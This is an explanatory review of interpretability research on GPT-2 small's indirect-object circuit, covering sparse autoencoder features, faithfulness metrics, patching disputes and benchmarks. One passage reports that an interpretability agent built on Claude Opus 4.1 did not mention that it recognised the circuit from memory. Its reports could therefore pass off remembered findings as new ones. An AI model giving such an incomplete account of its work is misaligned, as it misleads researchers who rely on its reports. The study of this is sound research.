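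These descriptions cover when features are active, not the effects of changing them. They also can't distinguish "second name" from "name after 'and'", because the two coincide in ordinary IOI sentences and the possible labels included only the first. They are still consistent with the key features that Kissane and colleagues found upstream of head 9.9.

The name movers' outputs contain features that predict a name. Each strongly raises the logit of one name, and its activation comes from earlier mentions of that name. Kissane and colleagues found a fairly large number of these among the first 30 randomly chosen features they inspected, so they suggested that copying names may account for a surprising share of what the late attention layers do. A sample of 30 can't establish that, but it shows that such features are active outside IOI sentences.

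An SAE may not have a separate feature for "Mary". In the output of head 9.9, Makelov and colleagues show one feature that responds to a single name and another that responds to 23. They report that their SAEs mostly seem to represent names through small, overlapping groups. Suppose one feature raises the logits of Mary and Lisa by 2, and another raises those of Mary and Anna by 2. When both are active, Mary gains 4 while Lisa and Anna gain 2 each, so the two features together single out Mary. A search for a "Mary comes next" feature could then fail even though the SAE has the features needed to predict her.

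Some of these groups look odd at first but make more sense on ordinary text. One feature is active when the IO name begins with "E". On web pages, it is active immediately before words that begin with "E", draws on earlier words with that initial, and raises the logits of other words that share it. It seems to be part of a general mechanism for repeating words from the context, which the model uses for names in IOI sentences.

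Makelov and colleagues also tested the name movers' output features by intervention. They used the F₁ score to pick out features that a label describes well, then ran two tests with a second prompt that has a different answer:

1. Give the well-described features their values from the second prompt, keep all others, and check whether the model switches to the second prompt's name.
2. Keep the well-described features, give all others their values from the second prompt, and check whether the model stays with the original name.

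With a cutoff of 0.6, both tests largely succeeded. With cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.8, the first test worked much less well, but keeping only the features that scored above 0.8 still preserved the original answer. Replacing the answer is probably harder than keeping it because everything outside the patched outputs still runs on the original prompt and pushes the prediction towards its name. Even so, these tests are stronger evidence than reading the texts on which a feature is active, because the features changed the prediction in the direction that their labels imply.

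In layer 10, Kissane and colleagues also found suppression features, which work against the prediction by lowering the logit of a word that has already occurred. The activation of these features comes from the word's earlier occurrence. Head 10.7 contributes most to them, as expected from its role in copy suppression. But the layer 10 dictionary reconstructs activations on IOI prompts poorly, so it can't be used to measure how much each feature suppresses "Mary".

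### The assembled chain

The tables below combine the head and feature studies. "Ablation", which includes patching, means that researchers changed an activation and measured the effect. "Attribution" means that they calculated a contribution, and "inspection" means that they judged a feature by the texts that activate it.

Kissane and colleagues removed single features from the attention outputs of layers 3, 5 and 6 at S2. Makelov and colleagues edited small sets of features in the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, including the name movers' queries and keys. But those edits used other dictionaries, so they didn't test the features that the tables list between S2 and the name movers' attention. The evidence for those features is still attribution or inspection, although the model chooses between the names in this part of the circuit.

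The studies also differ on what head 5.5 writes. Kissane and colleagues found that it is the main source of features for both name orders, but the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on this head mostly produced features that are active when the IO name comes first. Kissane and colleagues decomposed the whole layer rather than a single head, which may explain the difference.

**John-first: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"**

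| Step | Position | Heads | Features | Effect on the next step | Evidence | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the word after "John" | 3 ("and") | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous word was "John" | Induction heads can find "and" | Heads: ablation. Features: attribution | Features traced on one prompt |
| Mark Mary's place | 4 (Mary) | Previous token heads | Name after "and" | Gives "Mary" a key that a query can match | Attribution, inspection | No ablation of these features |
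| Mark the repetition | 10 (S2) | 5.5; also 3.0, 6.9 | 7515, 27535: first stood before "and" | Supplies the position signal | Feature ablation | May not be the whole signal |
| Move the signal | 14 (END) | 8.6; also 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | The layer 5 features; an association feature | Changes the name movers' queries | Heads: ablation. Features: attribution | Why these heads attend to S2; weak dictionaries in layers 7 and 8 |
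| Choose a position | 14 (END) | 9.9; also 9.6, 10.0 | Repetition features paired with "name after 'and'" | Raises attention to "Mary" | Attribution | Score for "John" not reported |
| Copy the name | 14 (END) | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Single names and groups of names | Raises Mary's logit | Feature ablation, inspection | No agreed set of name features |
| Suppress the prediction | 14 (END) | 10.7, 11.10 | Suppression of an earlier word | Lowers Mary's logit slightly | Heads: ablation. Features: inspection | Features' share on IOI unknown |

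The last two steps appear to be the same on the Mary-first prompt, so the second table stops at the choice of position.

**Mary-first: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"**

| Step | Position | Heads | Features | Effect on the next step | Evidence | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Mary as a central entity | 2 (Mary) | Not reported | Centered Entity | Gives "Mary" a key that a query can match | Attribution, inspection | One prompt; no ablation |
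| Mark John's place | 4 (John) | Previous token heads | Name after "and" | Gives "John" a key that a query can avoid | Attribution, inspection | No ablation of these features |
| Mark the end of the phrase | 5 ("went") | Not fully reported | "A and B" has just occurred | Induction heads can copy this to S2 | Attribution | One prompt |
| Mark the repetition | 10 (S2) | 5.5; also 3.0, 6.9 | 44256, 3047: first stood after "and" | Supplies the position signal | 44256: ablation. 3047: attribution | May not be the whole signal |
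| Move the signal | 14 (END) | 8.6; also 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | The layer 5 features; an association feature | Changes the name movers' queries | Heads: ablation. Features: attribution | Why these heads attend to S2; weak dictionaries in layers 7 and 8 |
| Choose a position | 14 (END) | 9.9; also 9.6, 10.0 | Repetition features paired with "name after 'and'"; association feature paired with Centered Entity | Lowers attention to "John"; raises attention to "Mary" | Attribution | Relative size of the two effects unknown |

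## Testing whether the circuit is the real mechanism

A circuit diagram can fit every attention pattern and still be wrong about how the model reaches its answer. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their 26-head circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Later work has adopted these criteria and shown that the scores can easily be misleading.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

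All three criteria use F(C), the average logit difference when the experimenter replaces the output of each head outside the circuit C with that head's mean output over ABC prompts. F(M) is the average logit difference for the whole model M. K stands for any set of nodes in the circuit, v stands for a single node, and "\" means "without".

faithfulness gap = | F(M) − F(C) |

incompleteness for K = | F(M \ K) − F(C \ K) |

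minimality score of v, given K = | F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K and v)) |

A good circuit has a small faithfulness gap and low incompleteness for every set of nodes K, meaning the circuit and the model still match after K is removed from both. Each node v in the circuit also needs a high minimality score for at least one K.

An example with two identical circuits shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose C₁ and C₂ run in parallel, and the model has a logit difference of 4 if either works and 0 if neither does. A researcher who finds only C₁ will measure F(C₁) = 4, the same as the full model, but miss half of the mechanism. Removing C₁ from both the researcher's circuit and the model reveals the omission. The researcher's circuit is then empty and has a logit difference of 0, but the model still has a logit difference of 4 because C₂ is intact, so the incompleteness is 4.

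Adding C₂ to the circuit solves that problem, but now every node looks unnecessary, because removing any one of them leaves the other circuit to perform the task. The minimality test therefore allows the experimenter to remove a set K of nodes first. If K is C₂, removing any node of C₁ then lowers the score from 4 to 0.

For the IOI circuit, F(M) is 3.56 and the faithfulness gap is 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference.

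Completeness is harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small incompleteness scores. They then built sets greedily, adding one head at a time from ten random candidates, and found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. One of these sets contains name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous token head 2.2. The circuit therefore fails this test badly, but the sets mix several classes of heads, so they don't reveal an obvious missing part to add.

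Every head passed the minimality test with a score of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but that threshold is low. Removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 lowers the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after many other heads have been removed. The test also uses the absolute value of the change, so a head can pass even if removing it raises the logit difference. For example, removing 9.6 when name movers 9.9 and 10.0 are already missing raises it from 1.91 to 2.11. The evidence is much stronger for S-inhibition head 8.10, whose removal after the other three heads in its class lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24.

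Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit with half as many heads as the full one. It has no backup heads, negative name movers or "fuzzy" heads, yet its faithfulness gap is only 0.1, probably because the effects of some omissions cancel out. Removing the two negative name movers from the full circuit raises its score to 4.07, so leaving them out can offset the loss of heads that raise the score.

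The naive circuit does much worse than the full circuit when random sets or whole classes of attention heads are removed, because the model then keeps far more of its performance than the naive circuit does. Comparing the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have led to choosing the less complete one. The full circuit's advantage is limited, though, since the greedy search found similarly large failures in both.

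Self-repair, in which other heads take over from a disabled one, makes all of these results harder to interpret. A completeness test, for example, requires the circuit to include heads that do little until other heads are disabled. Including them is reasonable when predicting how the model responds to damage, but less clearly so when explaining how it completes an ordinary sentence.

### How the score depends on the ablation

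The 87% figure depends on how the test is run. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that the score changes a great deal when the same circuit is tested with a different method.

| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit to ablate | Whole heads | Single connections | Substantially higher |
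| Replacement value | Mean over ABC prompts | Value from one ABC prompt | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Token positions | Follows the positions in the circuit | Ablates at every position | Lower |
| Prompts behind each mean | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| Order of calculation | Average the logit differences, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

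The choice between heads and connections matters because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it as a set of heads. Their test let the heads in the circuit influence one another through connections that are not in the diagram. Cutting those connections as well tests the hypothesis more closely, and it raised the median score well above 100%. The extra connections presumably reduce the model's preference for "Mary" on balance, so removing them makes that preference too strong.

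The order of calculation matters, as an invented example with two prompts shows. Suppose the model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.

- Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%.
- Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

Scores on real prompts vary even more. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers are expected when the model scores the two names almost equally, because the denominator is then close to zero. But the wide middle range means that the circuit matches the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual sentences. The circuit also scores consistently higher on John-first prompts than on Mary-first prompts, a difference that the combined average doesn't show.

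The original results may show the same sensitivity. The intact circuit scores 3.10 in the faithfulness test but 2.62 in the minimality table. Different prompts or averages could explain the gap, which is larger than the effects of many individual heads.

Some of these choices have a right answer. If a diagram specifies connections and positions, the test should ablate individual connections and treat each position separately. For other choices, Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. A circuit that still works when everything outside it is set to zero must include the parts that determine that a name should come next. If activations outside the circuit are instead replaced with their means over ABC prompts, the circuit only has to choose between the names.

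Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection in this transformer carries only information about token positions. Replacing its value with one from another prompt has no effect, because the positions are the same in every prompt, but zero ablation removes the information. Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, and three automated search methods had failed to recover that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the methods' type of ablation, and made all three methods search over connections, the methods recovered it perfectly.

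The same caution applies when researchers judge search methods against the published IOI circuit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* describes this circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, because its discoverers worked by hand and gave each group of heads a position and a role. But the choice of contrast affects whether the induction heads stand out, so a search method that doesn't use ABC prompts could miss them without making an error on the task its own contrast defines.

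### The dispute over patching a direction

Ablating whole heads can't show which part of a head's output carries the position signal. A finer experiment patches a single direction in an activation. If v is a direction of length one, the experimenter changes only how far the activation a extends along v, and takes the new value from another prompt's activation a′:

patched a = a + ( v · a′ − v · a ) v

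Suppose that the model then behaves as if the names had changed places. It is tempting to conclude that v is where the model stores their order. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this conclusion can be wrong, and they use a tiny network to show how. The network turns a number x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and calculates its output as

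output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

On a normal run, h₃ alone determines the output. h₁ varies with x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. If we patch from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for x = 5, even though the patch left h₃ unchanged. The patch used the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, a route the network never uses on a normal run.

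Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired change in the output. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, to make the model output the S name. One search covered the activations inside the layer 8 MLP at END. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but is not part of the circuit. Another search covered the residual stream just after the MLP.

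In the table, a fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average.

| What was patched at END | Fall in logit difference | Predictions that switched to the S name |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole activation inside the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
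| Same direction, without the part that the name movers' queries can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The other rows give two reasons to doubt the MLP direction's apparent partial success. Patching the whole activation slightly helps the model do the task, so the layer doesn't normally carry a signal that favours the wrong name after a swap. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when one removes the part of it that has no influence on the layer's output. The MLP compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on that output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices.

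The residual-stream direction passes the same checks. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence that the position signal at END is nearly a single two-valued quantity, but it doesn't show whether that quantity is the order of the names or their relation to "and".

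Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a real distributed representation will usually have a part that appears disconnected. To show that the test is too strict, they apply it to h₃ in the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues had treated as the faithful direction. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even h₃ seems to fail the test.

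That calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length, but patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, here (0, 2, 1)/√5. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), which has a component of 4/√5 along this direction, and each unit along it adds √5 to the output. The output therefore rises by 4, to 5, and h₃ passes after all. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same vector. With only one output number, every direction that affects the output passes, so we can't use the tiny network to tell whether the test is too strict.

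Wu and colleagues have a better argument that the IOI experiment failed to find any relevant structure. In a model that does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, the MLP direction switched at most 4.2% of predictions. The comparable figure in their own work on another model was around 85%. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

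In practice, both readings imply that the trained direction in this layer doesn't show where GPT-2 small stores the order of the names. The remaining disagreement is largely about what counts as a part of the model. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden values in the tiny network could make the misleading direction the faithful one. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's activations with the residual stream, and they treat the boundary between those components as meaningful.

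The dispute matters for sparse autoencoders because their features are also directions. Editing a feature may change the prediction as its label implies, but through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The residual stream at END is less prone to this problem because everything earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through it.

### What a feature circuit still has to prove

A feature circuit can score well because of its error terms, the uninterpreted parts of the activations that its features don't describe. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5 and falls to 0.5 when every node is ablated. A circuit of features and error terms has a logit difference of 3.2, which drops to 1.4 without the error terms. Measured as a share of the difference between 3.5 and 0.5, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 with the error terms and 0.3 without them, so two thirds of its score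 depends on the error terms.

Leaving out the error terms is only a partial solution, because a low score could mean either that the circuit is wrong or that the dictionaries are poor. On IOI, the dictionaries fail the layer-by-layer check from layer 7 onwards, where the model uses the position signal to choose a name. Reporting scores with and without the error terms at least shows how large the problem is.

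A circuit's faithfulness score can be too high as well as too low. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports feature circuits for sentences that stay ambiguous until a later word. Their faithfulness ranged from 0.07 to 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match. At 3.48, the circuit's preference between continuations is much stronger than the full model's, so the circuit explains the model no better than one with a low score. Including more features by lowering the threshold brought the score closer to 1, but slowly and unevenly. This suggests that some of the missing features oppose the prediction, much as the negative name movers do on IOI.

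An attribution score has a different weakness. It can differ greatly from the effect of removing the feature, as in the invented four-feature graph above.

The attributions for IOI are therefore best read as predictions. If the model uses the path through heads 8.6 and 9.9, removing the repetition features from 9.9's query should lower the head's attention to "Mary" on John-first prompts and raise its attention to "John" on Mary-first prompts. Removing unrelated features of similar strength should have neither effect. If only one of the two effects appeared, the account would be right for only one name order.

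In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied such interventions to simpler features, which respond to one vocabulary item and its variants, in six models and three families of SAEs. They subtracted one feature at a time from the residual stream wherever it was active and measured the change in its token's logit. For comparison, they did the same with other features of similar strength.

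In 178 of 208 layer conditions, removing a single-token feature lowered its token's logit significantly more than removing a control feature did. GPT-2 small is not included in the 208 because it was tested at only one layer, but its result was also significant.

These effects are often small. Removing a proper-noun feature, the type closest to the names in IOI, lowered the logit by 0.07 on average, and only 13% of these features changed it by more than 0.1. For number features, the average fall was 0.52. The study calls a feature "necessary" if removing it has a reliable effect, even if the model still works without it.

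The measure also differs from a circuit's task. For a "Mary" feature, it records how likely the model is to output "Mary" at positions where the feature is active, often just after the model has read the word. Part of the effect could be nearly automatic, because the feature's direction resembles the token's vector. Cho and colleagues tested this by comparing the features with others that were equally close to a token's vector, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases. That answers the objection reasonably well, but it doesn't show that later heads use the feature to solve a task.

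In the smaller Gemma models, removing features in late layers lowered the token's logit more, while removing features in early layers disrupted the following layers more. A feature at S2 in layer 5 could therefore matter a great deal to IOI while hardly affecting the logits directly, so a test of the "and" features should also measure changes in the S-inhibition heads and name movers.

The most troubling result is that a feature's importance partly depends on how its dictionary was trained. When Cho and colleagues removed a feature and read out a prediction at the same layer, the token's rank stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of features in the LlamaScope family, compared with 62–71% in the GemmaScope family on the Gemma 2 models. The two families describe different base models, but dictionaries for a single Gemma model also differed. The type of activation function didn't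 explain those differences, which leaves the training data, dictionary size and other details of training as candidates. A claim about an IOI feature therefore needs to be tested again when the dictionary changes.

### Benchmarks and remembered answers

*MIB* is a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, and IOI is one of its four circuit tasks. Its IOI dataset is broader than the original, with 43 templates, 166 first names, 247 places and 319 objects. The training and test sets use different templates and words. ABC prompts serve as the contrast. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses the same fixed pairs of prompts, so a method can't benefit from choosing an easier contrast.

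The benchmark measures how faithful a method's circuits are at many sizes, rather than whether the method recovers the published heads. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the curve lies from a perfect match with the full model, so zero is best. An invented example, with three circuit sizes and simple averages in place of areas, shows how the two measures can disagree.

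| Method | Faithfulness at three sizes | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.6, 1.5, 1.0 | 1.03 | 0.30 |

Method B scores best on CPR because one of its circuits outperforms the model. On IOI, a circuit can outperform the model by leaving out the negative name movers, so CMD is the better measure of whether a circuit explains the model. CPR is more useful if the goal is only to find the parts that help performance.

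*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two approaches to finding circuits worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark. One combined the results of several methods, and the other filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. Both make sense because a single score can change a lot with the prompts, but a circuit that is stable across one set of prompts may still fail on a different kind of sentence.

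After researchers find the heads that matter for IOI, they still have to explain what each one does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tests an agent on this task, built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives 20 prompts and a list of heads already known to matter, runs its own patching experiments, and describes what each head does. Another model, GPT-5, then judges whether the descriptions match those of the human researchers.

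When the experimenters asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run anything, it correctly named all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads. It also made mistakes, such as listing previous token head 2.2 among the duplicate token heads. During the task, the agent didn't mention that it recognised the circuit, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original terms. Someone who read only its reports could easily have mistaken remembered findings for new ones.

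To measure how much the agent relied on memory, the experimenters mixed its experimental results with a shuffled copy of them:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent's accuracy fell substantially, but only when α was above 0.7. The noise would have made little difference if the agent were only reciting, so memory alone can't explain its performance. At lower noise levels the test is ambiguous, because the agent might have recovered the pattern from the noisy data or filled the gaps from what it already knew.

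Agreement with published labels is an imperfect way to score an agent's descriptions of attention heads. In a version of the IOI circuit for another model, Pythia-160M, earlier researchers labelled head 2.6 a previous token head. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that described the head more accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the label.

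*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes a test that doesn't need an answer key. The test swaps the weights of two heads and measures how much the model's predictions change, assuming that heads with the same function are interchangeable. It then scores a grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more alike within groups than between them. The published IOI groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. This is modest independent support for the published groups. But the test evaluates only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still describe their functions wrongly.

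IOI is still a good test for methods that have no access to the literature, such as a search that ranks connections by patching. A language model's correct answer on GPT-2 small is weak evidence of research ability, because its training data may include descriptions of the circuit, and this is more likely for newer models. Tasks without a published answer are safer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds its test of circuit explanations on InterpBench, a collection of models that researchers trained to contain known circuits.

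### A checklist for a claimed feature circuit

The right-hand column applies each question to the chain of features traced for IOI.

| Question | Answer for the IOI features |
|---|---|
| Do the researchers state the prompts, contrast, replacement value, positions and measure? | Largely yes, but the methods differ between studies, so their scores aren't comparable. |
| Do the features reproduce the behaviour without the error terms? | Not through the late layers, where the dictionaries reconstruct IOI poorly. |
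| Does the circuit match the model on individual prompts and in both name orders? | The features were traced separately for each order, but mostly from averages or single prompts. |
| Does it still match after the circuit and the model lose the same parts? | Wang and colleagues tested this for heads, and the greedy search found large failures. |
| Has anyone intervened on the links as well as the features? | Path patching supports the link from layer 5 to the S-inhibition heads. The feature link from there to the name movers' attention rests on attribution. |
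| Could an edit work by a route that the model doesn't normally use? | The direction in the residual stream at END passes this check. The individual features need their own. |
| Do the features matter more than controls of similar strength? | The three layer 5 features stood out among hundreds of active ones, but a matched control would be a stricter test. |
| Does the finding survive a change of dictionary? | Two groups with different dictionaries found similar roles for "and", but different lists of heads. |
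| Does the explanation predict what happens on new sentences? | Replacing "and" weakened the signal, as predicted. Sentences that separate name order from "and" would test it harder. |

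## Where the circuit changes or fails

Wang and colleagues based their circuit diagram on sentences that mention one name twice and the other once. They used it to design sentences that should mislead the model. If early heads detect repeated names and later heads steer the prediction away from them, a second mention of "Mary" should make the model less likely to predict that name.

### Sentences that repeat both names

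The model does worse when the prompt repeats the correct name, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to", although this is no harder for a human reader than the original. Repeating Mary cut the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases. An extra mention of John did no harm, so the longer text can't explain the drop. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the failure was predicted from the circuit and the model's ordinary performance gave no reason to expect it.

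The three-step rule gives no answer when both names occur twice, but the model still prefers "Mary" in more than three quarters of these sentences. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined how the model does this, using prompts that mention the IO name twice (DoubleIO) or three times (TripleIO). The original circuit performed better on these prompts than the full model did.

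The paper calls the cause "S2 Hacking". In the published circuit, only the S2 position has a path to the duplicate token heads, and the ablation cuts the paths from all other positions. The circuit can therefore detect that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is too, while the full model receives both pieces of information. Labelling one position as S2 determined in advance which repetition would count.

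To get closer to the full model, the researchers restored the paths from the extra mentions of the IO name, which took 10 edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. Faithfulness was closest to perfect when the circuit included the paths from every repeated name. The new circuits reuse all the components of the old one, so the list of heads carries over to these sentences better than the connections do. A high score on a new kind of prompt can mean that the circuit lacks whatever makes the full model perform worse.

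### Whether the circuit reproduces the model's errors

GPT-2 small also sometimes scores the S name above the IO name on ordinary IOI prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, counted 884 such errors in 100,000 prompts. Errors this rare hardly affect an average over all prompts. A "circuit" that always output the IO name would agree with the model on more than 99% of prompts and reproduce none of its errors.

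They therefore measured agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, the circuit must give the same wrong name to count as agreeing. The table shows the results with mean ablation. Edge Pruning is a search method that trains an on–off gate for each edge.

| Circuit | Size | Agreement on successes | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
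| Published circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The published circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 in this experiment, so the usual score did not indicate a problem. The three automated methods were all designed to match the model's full output distribution rather than the right answer, but they also missed most of the errors.

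The published circuit agrees with a much smaller share of errors than of successes, and this gap isn't explained by errors being close calls that any small disturbance would flip. Zhang and colleagues paired errors with successes on which the model's two logits were about equally far apart. The circuit still agreed with 94.9% of these successes and only 14.8% of the errors.

Using resampling ablation from an ABC prompt instead of mean ablation raises agreement on errors to 40.6%. But this version of the circuit also gives the wrong name on 28.7% of the paired successes, so much of the improvement comes from making more mistakes in general. Similarly, giving errors half of the total weight during an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on successes from 98.7% to 91.0%.

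A more successful approach was to look for missing parts. Zhang and colleagues searched all 144 heads at 25 kinds of token position and added 63 combinations of head and position to the published circuit. They then tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong:

- Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%.
- Agreement on successes fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.
- Random additions with the same structure reached between 17.3% and 41.3% on errors.
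- Adding a constant to the S name's logit, at about the same cost in successes, reached 20.4%.

The controls show that the added heads contain information about particular errors and don't simply push the circuit towards the wrong name. But with these heads, the circuit has more than three times as many parts and is much harder to understand as an explanation.

The researchers traced the 137 newly reproduced errors and found two influences that the published diagram leaves out. One is the object being given. The added heads read information at the object's position, which alters what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. When the researchers replaced that information with what the same heads would have read from the word "snack", the circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections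 disappeared. The experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters.

The other influence is the correct name, the indirect object (IO). Five heads in the first layer change its representation, which changes the keys that the name movers match later. Patching only those keys into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching the keys at John's positions reproduced none. Patching the altered S-inhibition signal reproduced 120, so some errors can arise by either route.

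In one traced example of the second kind, the model fails to retrieve "Katie", which was also the indirect object in the nearly tied pair of Lisa and Katie. One shared name is weak evidence that failures cluster on particular names, but differences in how the first layers represent names could plausibly cause such clustering.

The 2022 diagram omits the direct object, and on most prompts it doesn't need to include it. The averaged circuit explains how the model usually gets the answer right. But when the model fails on a particular sentence, the circuit often still gives the correct answer, so it doesn't explain the failure.

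### The audit that reports 79.7% accuracy

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that GPT-2 small solves 79.7% of IOI prompts and describes this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but their figure was 99.3%. The two papers score the model differently, which probably explains most of the gap.

Wang and colleagues counted a success if the IO name's logit was higher than the other name's. The audit counted a success only if the first word the model generated was the IO name. If the model continues "gave the keys to" with "the", it fails the audit even if "Mary" scores far above "John". This may well happen, since the IO name's average probability on the original prompts is only 49%. The audit also used its own set of 300 prompts, with 29 names, eight objects and four sentence templates.

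Of the model's 61 failures, 42 came from the 45 prompts about "the keys". Its accuracy on the other 255 prompts was 92.5%. When the researchers generated new prompts with five random seeds, the model failed on 75% to 93% of the prompts about keys each time. They don't report what it wrote instead. The word "keys" might make the model confuse the two names, or it might make some other continuation more likely, in which case the IOI circuit could be working normally.

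The audit then looked for a cause among the 24,576 features of an SAE trained on the residual stream entering layer 8. One feature was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. Its automatic label concerns cryptographic keys, which suggests an appealing story in which the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names. Three checks count against it:

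1. Removing the feature at every token position didn't help. Accuracy on the prompts about keys went from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.
2. A simple classifier predicted failures equally well from the raw residual stream (AUC 0.929) and from the 100 features most associated with failure (AUC 0.927).
3. The feature ranked first with only one of the five random seeds.

The feature seems to detect the word "keys", whose presence correlates with failure for some other reason. The cause could still lie in an earlier layer or in several features together, because the ablation removed only one feature at one layer. The evidence for the "and" features in layer 5 is stronger because Kissane and colleagues selected those features by the effect of removing them.

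Both this audit and Zhang and colleagues' work suggest that the object affects the result. Researchers have usually treated objects as interchangeable words in a template. Averaging over objects can hide one on which the model almost always fails, so it would make sense to report results for each object separately.

### A circuit for each prompt

Averages also hide differences between prompts that the model answers correctly. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use a method called ACC++ to trace a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. ACC++ doesn't need a contrast prompt or a trained dictionary.

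It starts from a head's attention score, which depends on the product of the head's query and key matrices. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits that product into pairs of directions. Apart from details such as biases, the score between destination t and source s becomes

score(t, s) = sum over k of σₖ × ( uₖ · x(t) ) × ( vₖ · x(s) )

Each pair consists of a direction uₖ that the head reads at the destination and a direction vₖ that it reads at the source, and σₖ is the weight of the pair. A "signal" is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The tracing then works as follows:

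1. Find the heads that directly raise the answer's logit.
2. Choose one of these heads and a position to which it attends. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight.
3. Remove the signals in order of their estimated effect until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become links in the circuit.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote those signals.

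For GPT-2 small, an average IOI circuit has 85 components and 154 links. To compare two prompts, Franco and colleagues calculate the Jaccard distance between their sets of links:

distance = 1 − (links in both circuits) / (links in either circuit)

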